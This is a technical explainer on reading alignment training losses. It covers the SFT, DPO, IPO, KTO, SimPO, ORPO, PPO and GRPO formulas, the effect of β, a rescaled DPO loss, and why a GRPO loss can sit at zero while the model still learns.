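# Why training losses are not comparable across alignment methods, and how to read the curves

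## What a training loss is, and the two families of alignment method

A training loss is a number computed from a model's outputs. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Alignment training teaches a language model that already predicts text to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. The common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each has its own loss, but training software tends to log all of them under some variant of the word "loss".

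Suppose a team trains the same starting model in four ways and logs the losses to one dashboard. To use illustrative numbers, the supervised run shows a loss near 1.2, the DPO run 0.5, the PPO run 0.03 and the GRPO run 0.000. These losses can't be used to rank the runs, because they come from different functions, applied to different text, in different units. GRPO's lower loss therefore doesn't show that its run is the best, or that it is broken.

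### Tokens, log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

The vocabulary for this comes partly from statistics and partly from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a short textbook, covers most of it.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are chunks of words. In *Lecture 1* of a course based on the book, Lambert explains that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this step to produce a whole response. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is very small for anything longer than a sentence, so people take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 after "The sky is", the log-probability of that token is about −0.51. If the model then gives the full stop a probability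 of 0.9, that adds about −0.11, and the two-token response has a log-probability of about −0.62. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero mean more likely text.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. One example might be the question "What color is the sky?" with the answer "It is blue." The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the answer, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. Trainers usually leave the question out of the calculation, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*.

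A value of 1.2 per token for this loss means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.30 on average (a geometric mean, e^−1.2). None of the other three numbers on the dashboard can be converted into a probability of text in this way.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Imitation only works where someone can supply a response worth copying. Much of what people want from a model can't be captured in a loss function, and Lambert gives this as the reason for using human judgments as a proxy in *Preference Data*. It also means that no loss on the dashboard, however low, directly measures human approval.

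The judgments mostly come as preference pairs, in which two responses to one prompt are marked, one as chosen and the other as rejected. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more. The rejected one says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

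A reward model is trained on many such pairs to give any response a single numerical score, with chosen responses scoring above rejected ones. Only the differences between scores matter in that training. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score has no natural zero. A sample log in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training toolkit TRL, shows a score of 3.92 for a summary of one Reddit post and 6.84 for a summary of another. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the second summary is better, because the training pairs compare responses to the same prompt and do little to put scores for different prompts on one scale.

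### The policy, the reference model and the distance between them

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. It emphasizes that the model is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from just before DPO, PPO or GRPO training, typically after supervised fine-tuning. Developers use it to measure how far the policy has moved. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* uses the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another.

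KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix gives the standard formula, which for a policy P and a reference model Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, "blue" and "grey". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, it is zero. Real models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice trainers estimate the divergence from a sample.

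The margin, written Δ, is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. In the same toy case, suppose "blue" is the chosen answer and "grey" the rejected one. Relative to the reference model, the log-probability of "blue" has risen by 0.47 and that of "grey" has fallen by 0.92, so Δ is 0.47 + 0.92 = 1.39. DPO's loss depends only on Δ and a constant, β, that multiplies it.

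PPO and GRPO also have a β, which is often confused with DPO's. In PPO and GRPO, β is the KL coefficient, the weight on a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO uses the same letter because its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty. But the two constants enter the losses in different places, so setting them to the same value does not make two runs comparable. TRL's GRPO trainer sets β to zero by default, which removes the penalty, but DPO can't be trained with β at zero because its loss would be a constant.

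### Sampling and the advantage

Sampling a response means having the model generate one, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, so a trainer can compare them to see which is better.

The advantage measures how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. Suppose the policy answers one arithmetic problem four times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the average score is 0.25. Measured against that average, the correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. In GRPO, the responses to one prompt form a group, and the group's average score is the baseline. The usual version also divides the difference by the spread of the scores. PPO instead trains an additional model, the value model, to predict the score. That model has its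 own loss, so a PPO run logs at least two losses. In this example, the 0.03 on the dashboard is the policy's loss.

### Fixed data or freshly sampled text

The most useful way to divide alignment methods, for someone reading loss curves, is by the text on which they compute the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train on a fixed dataset of responses that exist before training starts. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss that is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the example responses. DPO minimises a penalty for failing to separate chosen from rejected responses, relative to the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes DPO as combining two older steps, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it, into a single supervised-style loss. IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO are related to DPO and also use preference losses on a dataset of judged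 responses.

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which means that they train on text that the current policy has just produced. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out the loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the log-probabilities for a KL penalty. The optimiser then updates the policy, and the next round begins with new responses. (For arithmetic or code, an automatic checker can take the place of the reward model.)

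Policy-gradient methods such as PPO aim to maximise the expected reward, less any KL penalty. Since optimisers minimise, the program builds a loss that is essentially the log-probability of each sampled response times its advantage, with the sign reversed. Following the gradient of this loss downhill makes better-than-average responses more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Training needs the gradient, and the value of the loss is more or less a by-product. Hugging Face advises PPO users to watch the reward after the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works.

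The DPO losses at step 10 and step 1,000 are computed on the same collection of pairs, so a fall between them reflects a change in the model, apart from variation in which pairs were in each batch. A GRPO loss at step 1,000 is computed on responses generated after step 10 and scored against an average that has also changed, so GRPO losses at the two steps don't measure the same thing, even within one run.

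Methods with different losses can still share a goal. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) presents PPO, DPO and GRPO as three approaches to the same objective, high reward with limited drift from a reference model. Two runs using different methods could in principle produce much the same model while logging unrelated loss values.

Researchers don't use the labels for these two families consistently. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, uses "on-policy" only for text sampled from the current model, and distinguishes it from "online", which in reinforcement learning usually means that data collection continues during training. The RLHF Book notes that people working on preference tuning use "on-policy" more loosely, to include data generated by the same model's checkpoint before tuning began. In that looser sense, an ordinary DPO run on a fixed dataset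 can count as on-policy.

Some methods combine features of both families. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview lists Online DPO beside GRPO among its online methods, so a run with "DPO" in its name may not use a fixed dataset. PPO often takes several update steps on one batch of responses, so by the later steps the responses come from a slightly older version of the model. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) alternates supervised and on-policy training within a single run. A jump in the loss of such a run may only reflect a switch from one loss function to the other.

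### Four things that set the size of a loss

One model can have two very different losses at the same moment. Thinking Machines' guide to DPO for its Tinker training service includes a sample log from a single run, with a DPO loss of 0.684 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.872 on test data. Four choices account for such gaps: the data, the function, the unit and the averaging rule.

The training loss can change while the model stays the same, because it depends on which text is scored. When a dataset separates prompts from responses, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* by default averages the loss over only the response tokens. Changing one setting adds the prompt tokens to the average.

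The function is whatever the program applies to the model's probabilities, and it can vary a lot under a single name. TRL's DPO trainer offers more than a dozen functions, can add several together using weights the user picks, and always logs the result as `loss`.

Losses also differ in their unit, which may be a token, a response or a pair. Hugging Face's formula for supervised fine-tuning sums the loss over all the tokens in a sequence, but the logged figure is the average per token. A 200-token response that averages 1.2 per token has a loss of 240 under the formula. DPO gives one value per pair of responses, whatever their lengths.

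The averaging rule can change the loss substantially, even when the model and the text are the same. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes three rules for combining token losses. Take two responses, one of 10 tokens that each contribute 0.2 to the loss and one of 90 tokens that each contribute 0.6. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.40. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives 0.56. Dividing the total by a constant, such as 2,000 (a maximum length of 1,000 tokens for each response), gives 0.028. The highest figure is twenty times the lowest.

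For the four runs on the dashboard, the choices look roughly like this:

| Run and loss | Data | Function | Unit | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.2 | Example responses from a dataset | Log-probability, sign reversed | Token | Mean over the tokens that count |
| DPO, 0.5 | Preference pairs from a dataset | Penalty that shrinks as the margin grows | Pair | Mean over pairs |
| PPO, 0.03 | Responses just sampled from the policy | Advantage times a ratio of probabilities, with limits, sign reversed | Token | Usually a mean over sampled tokens |
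| GRPO, 0.000 | Groups of responses just sampled from the policy | As for PPO, plus a KL penalty if switched on | Token | Any of the three above |

No two rows match in every column, so a reader can't tell which of the four runs is winning by comparing their losses directly. The reader first needs to know what a given value means for its own method, then what exactly the toolkit logged, what the shape of the curve can show, and how much of its movement is noise. The next questions are whether a lower loss goes with a better model at all and, if not, what to compare instead. One candidate is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. In Hugging Face's test of its PPO trainer, with the language model GPT-4o mini as judge, the model scored 33.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.7% after PPO.

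## Reading the value of a preference loss such as DPO

The DPO run on the example dashboard had a loss of 0.5. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know which formula the trainer used and the value of β, which multiplies the margin.

### What a DPO loss of 0.5 means

DPO builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. In this model, each response has a reward, and a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.88 when A's reward is higher by 2.

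Lambert derives the DPO loss from this model. The starting point is the aim of high reward, less β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that best meets this aim gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives β · log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving βΔ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to the recorded choice:

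DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, calls this "a simple cross-entropy loss". A loss of 0.5 therefore means that the policy, treated as a predictor of human choices, gave the recorded choices an average probability of about 0.61 (a geometric mean, e^−0.5). The 0.61 is the probability of a human choice, whereas the supervised run's 0.30 is the probability of a token.

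Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the value of β or the size of the model. This is the same loss as giving each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that losses of this type have the same value for any model measured against itself, while the cross-entropy loss of supervised training varies from model to model. If the first logged value is far from 0.693, then probably either the reference is not the starting model or the trainer has changed the loss or added to it.

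The DPO loss approaches its lower bound of 0 only as the margin grows without limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a risk of overfitting. If one response always wins in the data, the best policy under DPO gives the other response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty in the original objective. This is likely with small samples, because a response that 80% of people prefer may well win all of the few comparisons in the dataset. A DPO loss close to 0 may therefore be a sign of overfitting.

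Variants of DPO can change the minimum loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fraction ε of the preference labels are wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite label with weight ε. Its loss still starts at 0.693, but with ε = 0.1 it can't fall below 0.325.

For a single pair, a loss of 0.5 implies that βΔ is 0.43, so the margin Δ is 4.3 if β is 0.1 and 43 if β is 0.01. If 0.5 is the average loss over many pairs, these values are lower bounds on the mean margin, because the loss is a convex function of the margin and any spread in the margins raises the average loss.

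### Formulas, starting values and floors

The table compares the main preference losses with the supervised loss. The symbol *a* is the policy's average log-probability per token on a response, with *a*₊ for the chosen response and *a*₋ for the rejected one. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The starting values for DPO, IPO and KTO assume that training starts from the reference model.

| Method | Loss | Starting value | Floor | Unit |
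|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −*a* | Depends on model and text | 0 | Nats per token |
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | 0.693 | 0 | Nats per pair |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | (1/(2β))² | 0, at Δ = 1/(2β) | Squared nats per pair |
| KTO | 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response, 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one | 0.5 | 0 | None; one value per response |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(*a*₊ − *a*₋) − γ) | Depends on model and pairs | 0 | Nats per pair |
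| ORPO | −*a*₊ − λ log σ(log odds ratio) | Depends on model and pairs | 0 | Nats per token plus weighted nats per pair |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed **IPO** (identity preference optimisation) to address the overfitting problem. Its loss is the squared distance between the margin and a finite target, 1/(2β). The loss starts at 25 when β = 0.1 and at 2,500 when β = 0.01. Unlike the DPO loss, it rises again if the margin exceeds the target.

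An IPO loss of 0 doesn't guarantee that the policy prefers the chosen response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this is because the target is a fixed margin over the reference model, which may itself prefer the rejected response. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats. At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5 nats, so a policy with zero loss still favours the rejected response by 3 nats.

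Published formulas for IPO also differ by a constant or a scale factor. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first compare each pair's margin with a target of 1/τ or 0, depending on which response won (τ plays the role of β). Averaging that loss over both orders of a pair gives the formula in the table plus a constant, 1/(4τ²). With τ = 0.1, the averaged loss starts at 50 and has a minimum of 25. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) omits the constant, so its loss starts at 25 and has a minimum of 0. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), uses (βΔ − 1/2)², which multiplies the formula in the table by β² and starts at 0.25 for every β. All three losses reach their minimum at the same margin.

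In all of these formulas, Δ uses log-probabilities summed over whole responses, not averaged over tokens. If a toolkit divides by length first, the IPO loss in the table still starts at 25 for β = 0.1, but the target becomes 5 nats per token. For two 200-token responses, that is a total margin of 1,000 nats instead of 5. Anyone comparing IPO runs from two codebases should check the code for this, because the first logged value is the same either way.

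**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. In its formula, r is the log-probability of the response under the policy minus that under the reference model, and z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two. Both are 0 at the start, which gives a loss of 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by scoring prompts against responses that belong to other prompts in the same batch, so the loss on a response depends partly on the other examples in its batch.

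The starting loss is 0.5 when good and bad responses both have a weight of 1. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33 to compensate. With those weights and one good response for every ten bad ones, the average loss starts at about 1.06.

Some later work gives the KTO loss in a logarithmic form, −log σ(·), which starts at 0.693. This is a different loss, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that using it lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

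**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) and **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) have no reference model, so their losses have no fixed starting value. SimPO takes the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token, multiplies it by β, and compares the result with a target γ (*MDPO*, 2025). Suppose a policy starts with an average of −1.0 on the chosen response and −1.1 on the rejected one. With γ = 1, the loss is 1.17 at β = 2 and 0.693 at β = 10. This range of β is realistic, since the original paper, *SimPO* (2024), found that β = 10 worked better in some settings. A SimPO loss above 0.693 means only that the scaled lead is below the target, so the policy may still prefer the chosen response.

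*ORPO* (2024) adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss. The odds of a response are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean probability of its tokens, and the preference term falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Suppose the supervised loss is 1.2, which means p is 0.30 for the chosen response, and suppose p is 0.27 for the rejected one. With λ = 0.1, the setting in Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison, the preference term adds 0.06 to give a total of 1.26, so the ORPO curve mostly shows the supervised loss.

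### The same margin under different losses

Suppose training has produced a margin of 5 on one pair. KTO scores the two responses separately, so for KTO we also assume that the chosen response has gained 2.5 nats, the rejected one has lost 2.5, and z₀ is 0.

| Loss at Δ = 5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.668 |
| IPO, as in the table above | 0 | 2,025 |
| IPO, in the survey's form | 0 | 0.2025 |
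| KTO, mean of the two responses | 0.438 | 0.494 |

Every entry could describe the same policy. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss has reached its minimum, while the DPO loss has fallen less than a third of the way from 0.693 to 0. At β = 0.01, the IPO loss has fallen by about a fifth from its starting value, while the DPO loss has hardly changed. The margin would have to be 50 for the DPO loss to fall to 0.474 at this β.

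KTO needs the extra assumptions because Δ alone doesn't determine its loss. If both responses had become less likely, the chosen one by 5 nats and the rejected one by 10, Δ would still be 5, but the KTO loss at β = 0.1 would be 0.446 instead of 0.438. SimPO and ORPO are missing from the table because their losses can't be calculated from a margin over a reference model.

### DPO runs with different values of β

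The DPO row shows that even two runs of one method may not be comparable. The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. A reader can't tell from the loss alone which policy has moved further. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) examines this problem in detail.

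β also affects how fast the policy moves. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

−β · σ(−βΔ),

which is −β/2 at the start of training. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimiser that changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, cutting β to a tenth makes the first step ten times smaller. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradients at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01 and found them proportional to β to within about 2%. (IPO, as written in the table of formulas, behaves the opposite way. Its initial gradient is −1/β, so a smaller β means larger steps.)

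This complicates the usual understanding of β. Lambert's lecture gives the common rule that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move away. Kruzhilov tested the rule by training a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SGD on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. In the main comparison of four runs, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. A denser sweep put the peak slightly higher. A selection from it follows, with each run measured at its best validation epoch:

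| β | KL per token | Mean margin Δ | β × mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

The last column is what matters for the loss. It rises all the way down the table, so the DPO loss would tend to make the β = 0.3 run look best, although that policy had barely left the reference model. (The loss also depends on how the margins are spread around their mean, so the product is only a guide.)

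Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The gradient starts at β/2, so training effectively never starts when β is below 2τ, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone. Above this range, the margin stops growing at (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), which is largest when β is about 4.6τ. The estimate of τ for this sweep is about 0.0006, so the dead zone should end near β = 0.0012.

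The name is too strong, because the run at β = 0.001 was inside the zone and still reached a KL of 0.35, more than the 0.29 of a run at β = 0.02. The estimate of τ also comes from the same sweep that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit is only a consistency check. To the right of the peak, KL falls steadily as β rises, which matches the common rule.

Many people who run DPO will never encounter the dead zone, because AdamW, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of the factor β. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2. With AdamW on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference model only when β was about a millionth or less. The other problem remains with any optimiser, because the loss still depends only on βΔ.

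### Two runs with nearly the same loss

Kruzhilov's most useful experiment for a reader of loss curves is a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, again with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SGD. One run had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other had twice the β and half the learning rate. The product of β and the learning rate is the same in both runs, so Kruzhilov's model predicts that under SGD they stall at the same βΔ. The run with the larger β should get there first. Once the other catches up, the two should have nearly the same loss but different margins.

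| After six epochs, mean of four seeds | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token from the reference model | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Raw win rate | 41.5% | 61.4% |

The losses differ by less than 0.001, but the first policy is about three times as far from the reference model as the second. Its length-corrected win rate is 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It also scores about 2 points lower on IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge model to check instruction-following.

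Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on HelpSteer3, where the losses agreed to within 0.003 but the KL divergences differed about tenfold. The losses agreed less closely on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset. Two runs matched in the same way had validation losses up to 0.03 apart early on, and the training losses never converged. Each of these checks used a single seed.

Kruzhilov's experiments all used models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those. The main sweeps had at most five seeds per setting, and some settings had only one. The location of the peak, the threefold difference in KL and the 14-point gap could all change with a larger model or with training all the parameters. The central point, that equal losses at different values of β can come from different margins, follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the experiments.

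### A rescaled DPO loss

Kruzhilov proposes a small change to the formula, using a function known as the centred softplus:

rescaled loss = (1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2] = (DPO loss − 0.693) / β.

The second form shows why the best policy stays the same. For a given β, the change subtracts a constant from the loss and divides by a positive constant. This keeps policies in the same order, so the policy that minimises the DPO loss also minimises the rescaled loss. The gradient does change. It becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β, and the dead zone disappears.

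The rescaled loss starts at 0 and becomes negative as the policy learns. While βΔ is small, the loss is close to −Δ/2, so it tracks the margin Δ rather than βΔ. At Δ = 5, it is −2.19 for β = 0.1 and −2.47 for β = 0.01, while the standard DPO losses are 0.474 and 0.668.

The conversion is linear, so it works on averages, and anyone who knows β can apply it to an ordinary DPO log without retraining the model. For the UltraFeedback pair, validation losses of 0.5210 and 0.5219 become −17.2 and −8.6, which makes clear a difference that was hard to see in the standard curves.

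Even within DPO, the rescaled loss is only approximately comparable across β, although Kruzhilov presents it as comparable. The approximation fails once βΔ is large, because the rescaled loss has a floor of −0.693/β, which is −6.9 at β = 0.1 and −69 at β = 0.01. At a margin of 50, the rescaled loss is −6.9 at β = 0.1 and −21.9 at β = 0.01. A reader comparing runs with very different β should also look at the logged margins.

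A lower rescaled loss also doesn't mean a better model. In the UltraFeedback pair, the run at −17.2 had the lower win rate. Training with the rescaled loss isn't meant to improve the model either. Kruzhilov trained HelpSteer3 models with each loss, adjusting the learning rate so that the SGD steps matched. Over eight seeds, the length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the rescaled loss, with no statistically significant difference.

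Rescaling also doesn't make DPO's loss comparable with the losses of other methods, so a rescaled DPO loss of −2.2 can't be ranked against the supervised run's 1.2. IPO's loss is a squared distance from a target, KTO scores one response at a time, and SimPO and ORPO have no reference model from which to measure a margin.

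## Why a policy-gradient loss can stay near zero while the model learns

The PPO and GRPO runs on the example dashboard had losses of 0.03 and 0.000. A reader can convert a DPO loss of 0.5 into a probability, but not either of these losses. In the simplest kind of GRPO run, the positive and negative terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is zero at every step, whatever the model has learned. The gradients of those terms don't cancel, so the model can still learn.

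### Deriving the policy-gradient loss

Training aims to raise the expected reward on a prompt,

J = Σ π(y) · R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π(y) is the policy's probability of y, and R(y) is the reward. Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y) · R(y). No trainer can sum over every response. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), so

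∇J = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) · R(y).

This gradient is an average over the policy's responses, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0. The trainer can then replace the reward R(y) with the advantage A, which makes the estimate less noisy.

Training software needs a function to differentiate, so programmers work backwards from the gradient they want. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the usual choice. With the sign reversed for minimising, it is

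policy-gradient loss = −mean[A · log π(y)],

where the program treats A as a constant.

This choice determines the gradient but not the value. Another function, −mean[A · π(y)/π_old(y)], where π_old(y) is a frozen copy of the current probability, has exactly the same gradient at the current parameters, so the optimiser would take the same step with either. Suppose a batch holds one right answer, with a probability of 0.1 under the policy and an advantage of +1, and one wrong answer, with a probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −1. The first function has a value of 1.10 and the second has a value of 0.

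### Whether it is a loss at all

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, cautions that a policy-gradient loss is not a loss function in the usual sense and concludes that it "means nothing." An ordinary loss uses a fixed distribution of data and usually measures the performance that people care about. A policy-gradient loss must use data from the latest policy, and it doesn't approximate the expected reward, even on average. It is useful only because its gradient gives the right direction for an update at the current parameters, on data that those parameters generated. After the first step on a batch, the gradient is no longer guaranteed to do so.

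They add that pushing the loss towards minus infinity on one batch usually ruins the policy. For example, suppose a policy answers "What is 2 + 2?" with 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The batch holds one 4, with an advantage of +1, and one 5, with an advantage of −1, so the loss is 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899 has a much lower loss on the same batch, −2.30, but it is right 10% of the time instead of 40%. The loss drops because 5 has become very unlikely. The batch contains no 6, so the loss doesn't reflect that the policy now gives that answer about 90% of the time.

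Given a batch and a set of parameters, the optimiser reduces a policy-gradient loss as it would any other loss. If the batch is large and the step small, the expected reward should rise too, but the loss doesn't show by how much. The reward can also stay at zero while the policy improves. If a program earns a reward only when it passes all ten of its tests, a policy whose programs used to pass five and now pass nine still gets no reward.

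The reply is right about a single step, and it explains why training works at all. But each new batch brings new responses and new advantages, so OpenAI's warning about the logged curve is also right, and it matters more for someone comparing runs.

### The PPO and GRPO formulas

Both methods use the ratio form of the loss, with a limit on how far the ratio can usefully move. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO's policy loss is

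−mean over tokens of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A],

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, keeps this expression and changes what goes into it. For a group of G responses to one prompt,

GRPO loss = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ {min[ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ] − βk},

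where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i and the inner sum runs over those tokens. Every token in response i shares its group-relative advantage Aᵢ, here divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, whereas PPO gives each token its own advantage.

The last term is the KL penalty, in which β is the KL coefficient and k is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at one token:

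k = q − log q − 1, with q = reference probability / policy probability.

The term k is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.5, k is about 0.023.

PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantages, so the penalty affects the loss only indirectly. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss. The same amount of drift from the reference model can therefore appear differently in the two methods' logs.

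### Why the value is zero and the gradient is not

At the first update on a new batch, the current policy is the one that generated the responses, so ρ is exactly 1 for every token and clipping has no effect. Every token in response i then contributes −Aᵢ, and averaging over the response's tokens gives −Aᵢ whatever its length. This part of the loss is zero because the advantages are deviations from the group's mean and therefore sum to zero. At the first update of the run, the policy also matches the reference model, so k is zero too and the whole loss is 0.

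The gradient contains the same advantages, but each one multiplies the gradient of its response's log-probability. These vectors point in different directions, so their weighted sum is generally not zero. In Hugging Face's formula for TRL's GRPO loss, the ratio's denominator is a copy of its numerator, marked "no grad". The ratio therefore always equals 1, but the program differentiates only the numerator.

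Take a policy that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Its only parameter is z, the difference between their logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities), so the better answer has probability p = σ(z) and z starts at 0. The batch holds one of each answer, with advantages of +1 and −1. The loss is

−½ · [p/0.5 − (1 − p)/0.5] = 1 − 2p,

which is 0 at p = 0.5. Its derivative with respect to z is −2p(1 − p), or −0.5. One gradient step of size 1 raises z to 0.5 and the probability of the better answer to 0.62. If the next batch again holds one of each answer, the loss starts at 0 again, although the policy is now better.

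Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't have this problem. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO all as log-probability gradients multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so nothing in the loss cancels, and its value reflects how likely the examples are under the model. In GRPO the coefficients can be positive or negative, so terms in the loss can cancel.

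A run that makes only one update per batch is always at its first update. *DeepSeekMath* trained its 7-billion-parameter model this way, with 64 responses per question, and TRL also makes one pass over each batch by default. The advantage term in such a run stays at zero from start to finish. (It is also zero when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, but then the gradient from that group's rewards vanishes too.)

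### A real run with a loss of 0.0

In May 2025 a user posted a GRPO log on Hugging Face's forum under the title *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The model was learning to choose hints for a database's query planner, such as whether to allow a particular kind of join. It wrote four responses per prompt and was rewarded for their format and for the resulting query plan. All 48 log entries showed a loss of 0.0, with gradient norms between about 0.07 and 0.12. The final summary gave an average training loss of 0.0000217. The user asked whether the model had trained at all.

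Another forum member multiplied the last logged KL estimate, 0.00055, by 0.04, TRL's default KL coefficient at the time. The result, 0.0000221, was close to the final loss. Using the average of all 48 KL estimates, 0.000542, gives 0.0000217, which is even closer. The loss in this run was therefore almost entirely the KL penalty. The log entries probably showed 0.0 because such a small number rounds to zero.

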